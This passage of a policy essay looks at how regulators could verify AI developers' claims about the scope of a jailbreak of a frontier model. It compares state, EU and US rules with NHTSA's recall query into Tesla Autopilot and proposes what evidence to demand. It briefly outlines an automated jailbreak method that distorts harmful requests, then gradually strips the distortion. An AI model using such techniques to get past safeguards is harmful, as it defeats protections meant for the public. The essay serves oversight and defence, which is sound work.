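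Two other provisions could reveal evidence about scope. If a large developer promises in its framework to search for variants after every serious jailbreak, the attorney general can penalise the developer for skipping a search. But developers choose what to promise, so the risk of a penalty gives them a reason to promise little. The law also protects employees who manage these risks when they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general. Such an employee could use this protection if they had seen internal results that contradicted a public claim, but an outside researcher bound by a bounty programme's NDA could not.

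### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will give large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's officials will hear about incidents sooner than California's, but developers will have little time to search for variants of a vulnerability before they report it. UK AISI needed about two days just to extend its Fable 5 jailbreak from single questions to tasks with tools. An early report is most useful if the developer has to update it later.

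Illinois comes closer to independent checking. Its SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If the audits cover records of jailbreak tests, an auditor could compare those records with the developer's public statements. An annual audit would come too late to settle a dispute like the one in June, but developers might keep better records if they knew an auditor would read them.

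The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, that would make audits mandatory for frontier developers. The bill would also override local laws on AI development, so it might displace some of the state rules.

The EU AI Act gives officials the clearest power to run their own tests. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them against attacks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. As in California, an incident generally involves actual harm. But developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have, commit to including much more in each report. They should analyse the root cause, including the inputs used and any safeguards that failed, and report related patterns such as near misses. An engineer would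 need much the same information to start searching for variants.

Under the Act, the Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can demand access through the programming interface or by other technical means. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce these rules from August 2026.

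The European Commission can evaluate a model when the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate risks on the scale of the EU market, so a small jailbreak might not qualify. It does not appear to have used this power to check how far a jailbreak extends. To do that, it would need access to the classifiers as well as the model.

### Voluntary testing in the United States

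The US government has skilled testers but little power to make developers give them access. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed voluntary testing agreements with the body that became CAISI. CAISI has found flaws under these agreements, but a developer that disliked its findings could stop cooperating.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 kept this approach. *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) describes a voluntary 30-day review before release for models that meet certain benchmarks, which may be classified. The review could reveal that a model is dangerously good at hacking, but it would not measure a jailbreak discovered after release unless officials tested the model again. Anthropic released Fable 5 a week after the order, so the model couldn't have gone through a 30-day review under it.

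The order also divided testing among several agencies, including the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, instead of giving CAISI the central role. The Center for AI Safety writes that officials reportedly told CAISI a few days later to stop publishing its model evaluations. That could explain why the public learned of CAISI's praise for Fable 5's safeguards only through Anthropic. Government tests help officials even when the results are unpublished, but they do little to settle a public argument about how narrow a vulnerability is if outsiders can't read them.

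When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised the government early access to important models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and a chance to test each new safeguard independently. These promises would let officials test a fix, which is more than any US law requires. But Anthropic did not commit to handing over its variant results or user logs, and it decides which jailbreaks are significant. The company also called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

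### Export control

In June the Commerce Department issued an order under its export control powers, a much blunter measure. Export controls restrict who may receive sensitive goods or technology, and they can apply to foreigners inside the country as well as abroad. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model.

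An export control can stop a model within hours, and the government doesn't have to publish any measurement of the flaw first. That is an advantage if a jailbreak might be helping someone attack a power grid. But the order restricted users by nationality, which is unrelated to how far the jailbreak extended. It also took a useful tool away from defenders. An unnamed source told Defense One (2026) that some NSA analysts were losing access to Mythos.

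The order did lead to testing, because Anthropic wanted its products back. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the government had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Officials thus gained a power of approval that no federal law on AI models had given them, without having to say what evidence would satisfy them. The same pressure would not work with a downloadable model, because nobody can recall the copies.

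### How the US car regulator checks a fix

Car makers also make claims about the scope of a defect. When a company recalls cars, it states which ones have the defect and how it will fix them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can open an investigation, called a recall query, if it suspects that the recall covers too few cars or that the remedy doesn't work.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because the controls on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, might not prevent misuse. Tesla sent the cars a software update with larger warnings, stricter checks on drivers' attention, and one-week suspensions for drivers who repeatedly failed them. Just over four months later, NHTSA opened a query into that update (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024).

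NHTSA had several reasons to doubt the remedy. It knew of 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, and these included all three types of crash it had originally investigated. Its engineers tested cars with the cabin camera covered and found no difference in when the warnings began under the old and new software. Drivers had to switch on one part of the remedy and could switch it off, even while driving. Tesla had also released other updates for related problems without including them in the recall.

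In *Information Request ID RQ24009*, a letter dated 6 May 2024, NHTSA made 17 detailed demands of Tesla. It asked for the software version of every affected car and the date the car received the update. It also asked for the tests and reasoning behind each part of the remedy, internal messages about the recall, and recordings and other data from each later crash. Tesla had to list the changes it planned for the next 120 days as well as those it had already made.

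The agency also asked how many miles people had driven with Autopilot on, before and after the update. Without those figures, 20 crashes are hard to interpret. Twenty crashes over 100 million miles with the update installed would be ten times the rate of 20 crashes over a billion miles. A count of successful jailbreaks likewise means little unless the developer also reports the number of attempts.

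Tesla had eight weeks to answer. It risked penalties of up to $27,168 per violation per day, capped at about $136 million, if its response was incomplete or late. If NHTSA finds a defect and a maker refuses to recall its cars, a panel considers whether to force a recall (E&E News, *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*).

Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do "the least possible remedy". An AI developer that blocks only the reported prompt is open to the same criticism.

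By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure shows how many cars received the remedy, but not whether it works. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a conclusion to the query it opened more than two and a half years ago.

The agency has since opened a similar query into Waymo, whose driverless cars had passed stopped school buses. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo's fix. The fix may still have reduced the rate, since the cars may have driven more miles after it than before, but it didn't eliminate the problem.

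### Where the comparison fails

A successful jailbreak may look like any other conversation, and the only record is on the developer's servers. A serious car crash usually leaves a wreck and a police report, but even so, NHTSA has trouble when it relies on a company to report its own failures. In an audit it opened in August 2025, NHTSA (2025) noted that Tesla had submitted numerous crash reports months late, though most were due within one to five days.

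Attackers also look for weaknesses in a model's new safeguards, a problem that road conditions don't pose for a car's new software. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, gives an example. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that its latest defences had withstood 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak. The next month UK AISI published an automated attack that can improve a jailbreak even if the attacker sees only whether the system blocks each attempt. The method distorts harmful requests until some get through, then gradually removes the distortion while improving the attack. A regulator that had tested a fix in January and closed the case could have missed weaknesses that the new method would find.

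Car regulators also have a legal standard. They can order a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety, and decades of cases help them decide which risks are unreasonable. US law has no equivalent for jailbreaks. An official might prove that a jailbreak works on 40 kinds of request and still have no rule for deciding whether that is too many. The draft severity scales could eventually help, but developers wrote most of them.

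A query that takes years would also be nearly useless for AI, because the developer would probably have replaced the model by the time officials decided.

### What a regulator would need to request

NHTSA's letter is still a good starting point for a regulator that wants to check whether a jailbreak is narrow, because most of its demands have a close equivalent for jailbreaks.

| What NHTSA sought on Autopilot | What to request about a jailbreak | What officials could learn |
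|---|---|---|
| Details and recordings of each crash | The original report, with prompts, answers, model version and number of attempts | Whether the developer described the failure accurately |
| Tests and reasoning behind the remedy | Every variant tried, including failures, with the grading standard and stopping rule | Whether anyone searched for a wider failure |
| Crashes and miles driven, before and after the update | Logs of similar attempts, before and after the fix, with totals | Whether other people used the technique and how often it worked |
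| Related updates outside the recall, and planned changes | Other recent or planned changes to the safeguards | Whether the developer privately treated the weakness as wider |
| Its own tests of old and new software | Access to the system before and after the fix | Whether independent testers get the same results |

To check a claim that the jailbreak gives no uplift, officials would also need the baseline comparison. In June, this would have meant asking for Amazon's results for Opus and Mythos.

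The logs are the most urgent item. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, so if it were given as long to answer as Tesla was, much of the evidence could be gone by the deadline. On the day it opens a case, a regulator should order the developer to preserve the relevant logs. It could limit the intrusion on users by having the developer search for close matches and count them, and then inspecting a sample itself with names removed.

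Officials then need time to use their access. A reasonable schedule might give the developer three days to hand over the original report and its test results, and give officials two weeks to run variants on both versions. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so this schedule would have taken no longer.

CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA run a similar process permanently. They would receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, test it on other companies' models and grade its severity. The grade would reflect how many requests the jailbreak works on, whether it keeps working through long tasks, how dangerous the output is and how many people could obtain the technique. The government would then choose a proportionate response, from a simple patch to withdrawing the model.

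The proposal would separate measuring a flaw from deciding what to do about it, two steps the government failed to separate in June. But the NSA is an awkward choice to help run it. The Center for AI Safety cites a Financial Times report that the agency uses Mythos to conduct cyberattacks. If so, the NSA has its own interest in who can use such models and in keeping some jailbreaks secret. CAISI would be a better grader, with the NSA supplying expertise.

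### Cost, secrecy and delay

Officials may not have enough people for this work. WIRED reported in June 2026 that officials thought CAISI and the NSA lacked the staff to chase every jailbreak. Defense One's *At NSA, a leadership vacuum and staff cuts threaten operations and morale* (2025) reported buyouts and programme cuts at the NSA.

A regulator could save effort by making the developer do the first search and then checking a sample of the results. Suppose a developer reports that 300 variants all failed, but 30 of them actually work. If officials rerun 30 at random, they have about a 96% chance of finding at least one that works, assuming that working variants work every time. This would catch false or careless reporting. It would not reveal jailbreaks the developer never tried, so officials would still need to run a few full searches, preferably on the most dangerous cases.

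Developers will also object that the evidence contains trade secrets and working jailbreaks. NHTSA handles confidential material by requiring two versions, a complete one for the agency and a redacted one for the public. California lets developers redact their published safety documents, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the unredacted versions for five years.

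Companies can abuse rules that let them give a regulator details they withhold from the public. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver*, found that Tesla had reported to NHTSA that driver assistance was on in a fatal Missouri crash, but had blacked out the account of the crash in the public version. AI developers have a better reason to withhold the prompts that trigger a vulnerability than Tesla had to withhold that account. They have much less reason to withhold how many variants of those prompts they tried and how many worked, so a regulator could require them to publish those numbers.

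Delay is the hardest objection to answer. Leaving the model available during an investigation can let attackers keep using the jailbreak, but taking it offline deprives programmers and defenders of it, perhaps over a flaw that turns out to be trivial. A regulator could instead limit the affected abilities to users whose identity the developer has verified, which is one of the responses CNAS lists. It could also have the restriction lapse after three weeks unless officials publish a reason to extend it.
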